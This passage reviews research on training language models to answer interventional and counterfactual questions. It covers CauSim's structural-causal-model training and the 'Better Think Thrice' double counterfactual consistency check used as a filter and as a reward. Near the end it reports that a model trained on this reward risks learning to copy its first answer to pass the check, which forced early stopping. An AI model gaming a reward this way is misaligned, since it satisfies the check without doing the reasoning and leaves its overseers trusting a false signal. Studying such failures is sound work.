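| 5 | 8 | 21 | 34 | 44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 17 | 25 |

Training on code helped more than training on descriptions, even though the test used descriptions. The model trained on both did best on the larger SCMs, but it also saw twice as many questions. The scores are low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it gives the value of every variable, including the hidden values that the question leaves out.

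The gains carried over to SCMs from outside CauSim. On 300 school word problems that Astorga and colleagues had converted into code, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 36.4% on counterfactual questions and from 14.1% to 15.8% on interventional questions. When the same problems were given as loosely worded text, counterfactual accuracy rose from 12.2% to 18.9%. On three published networks from the bnlearn collection, it rose from 6% to 19%, from 7% to 15% and from 2% to 8%.

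The word problems don't show that abduction improved most, even though only the counterfactual questions require it. The two kinds of question are not paired, and the untrained model already did better on the counterfactual ones, which may have been easier to improve on.

Astorga and colleagues also counted how often at least one of several attempts was correct. After training, this rose only from 59.5% to 62.3% on the converted word problems, and by 1.0 to 1.5 points on the bnlearn networks. This suggests that on both sets, training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and enabled it to solve few new ones.

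A model can also learn from SCMs it wrote itself. On SCMs with five variables, Qwen2.5-7B's counterfactual score rose from 19.5% to 29.5% after training on its own SCMs and to 29.2% after training on GPT-5's. On SCMs with two variables, it scored higher after training on GPT-5's SCMs (72.8%) than on its own (65.3%). Astorga and colleagues expect this kind of self-improvement to level off, because a model can only practise on the kinds of SCM it can write.

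CauSim's main limitation is that the prompt always supplies the causal model, as code or in words. The training teaches a solver to reason within a given SCM, and most of these SCMs are deterministic once the hidden values are fixed. It does not teach a solver to build a causal model of headaches from stored knowledge or to weigh the hidden values by their probabilities, both of which Astorga and colleagues list as future work. They also caution that higher scores don't show that the network contains anything like an SCM, because it may have learned patterns that happen to work on these questions.

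### Intervention: changing a question and changing it back

Training with rewards normally requires known correct answers. *Better Think Thrice* avoids this with double counterfactual consistency, which checks whether a model returns to its first answer after changing a question and then undoing the change. The model makes up the change itself and answers the original, changed and restored questions in one response. The score is 1 if its first and last answers match and 0 otherwise.

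The method can filter responses by sampling new ones until the first and last answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. The score can also be the reward in reinforcement learning.

The check is best at catching errors in intervention. In one response, Phi-4 undid its change incorrectly, so its answers differed. A small Llama model repeated the change instead of undoing it. *Better Think Thrice* argues that the check also covers prediction, since the last answer depends on the changed version being right. But the last question repeats the original, so a model can answer it without using the second answer.

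Errors in abduction can pass unnoticed. Suppose a model overlooks Ravi's flat $3 fee and answers $643.28 for eleven trays. It then changes the order to nine trays and answers $526.32, which also omits the fee. When it changes the order back to eleven, it gets $643.28 again. The two answers for eleven trays match, so they pass the check, although all the totals are $3 too low. The benchmarks in *Better Think Thrice* do not include a variable hidden in this way, so the results are little evidence about abduction.

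The experiments used six open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The results depended on the task and the model:

- On school word problems with an added condition that changes the solution, both the filter and the reward substantially improved accuracy, and the reward did slightly better.
- On word problems with an irrelevant detail added, both methods again helped Llama and Phi. Qwen did worse, because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted its usual way of reasoning. With instructions but no examples, the filter improved Qwen's accuracy too.
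- On short programs in which the question replaced a piece of text, the Llama models improved and the others got worse.
- On the original word problems, the methods added little or nothing to what two worked examples achieved.

The researchers suggest that models have largely memorised the original word problems, which leaves little room for improvement. The comparison is also uneven, because the other methods gave one answer per question while the filter could reject answers and try again. Keeping only answers that a model gives twice might help even without changing the question, so a test against such a filter would show how much the intervention contributes.

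Using the check as a reward creates a further risk that the model will learn to copy its first answer, which it can see while writing the last one. The researchers found that they had to stop training early to prevent this. Asking the three questions in separate calls would hide the first answer but take more computation.

A solver can also check abduction without labels by putting the inferred hidden value back into the original case and seeing whether it reproduces the observation. This catches made-up values but not missing ones, because it doesn't test whether other values fit too.
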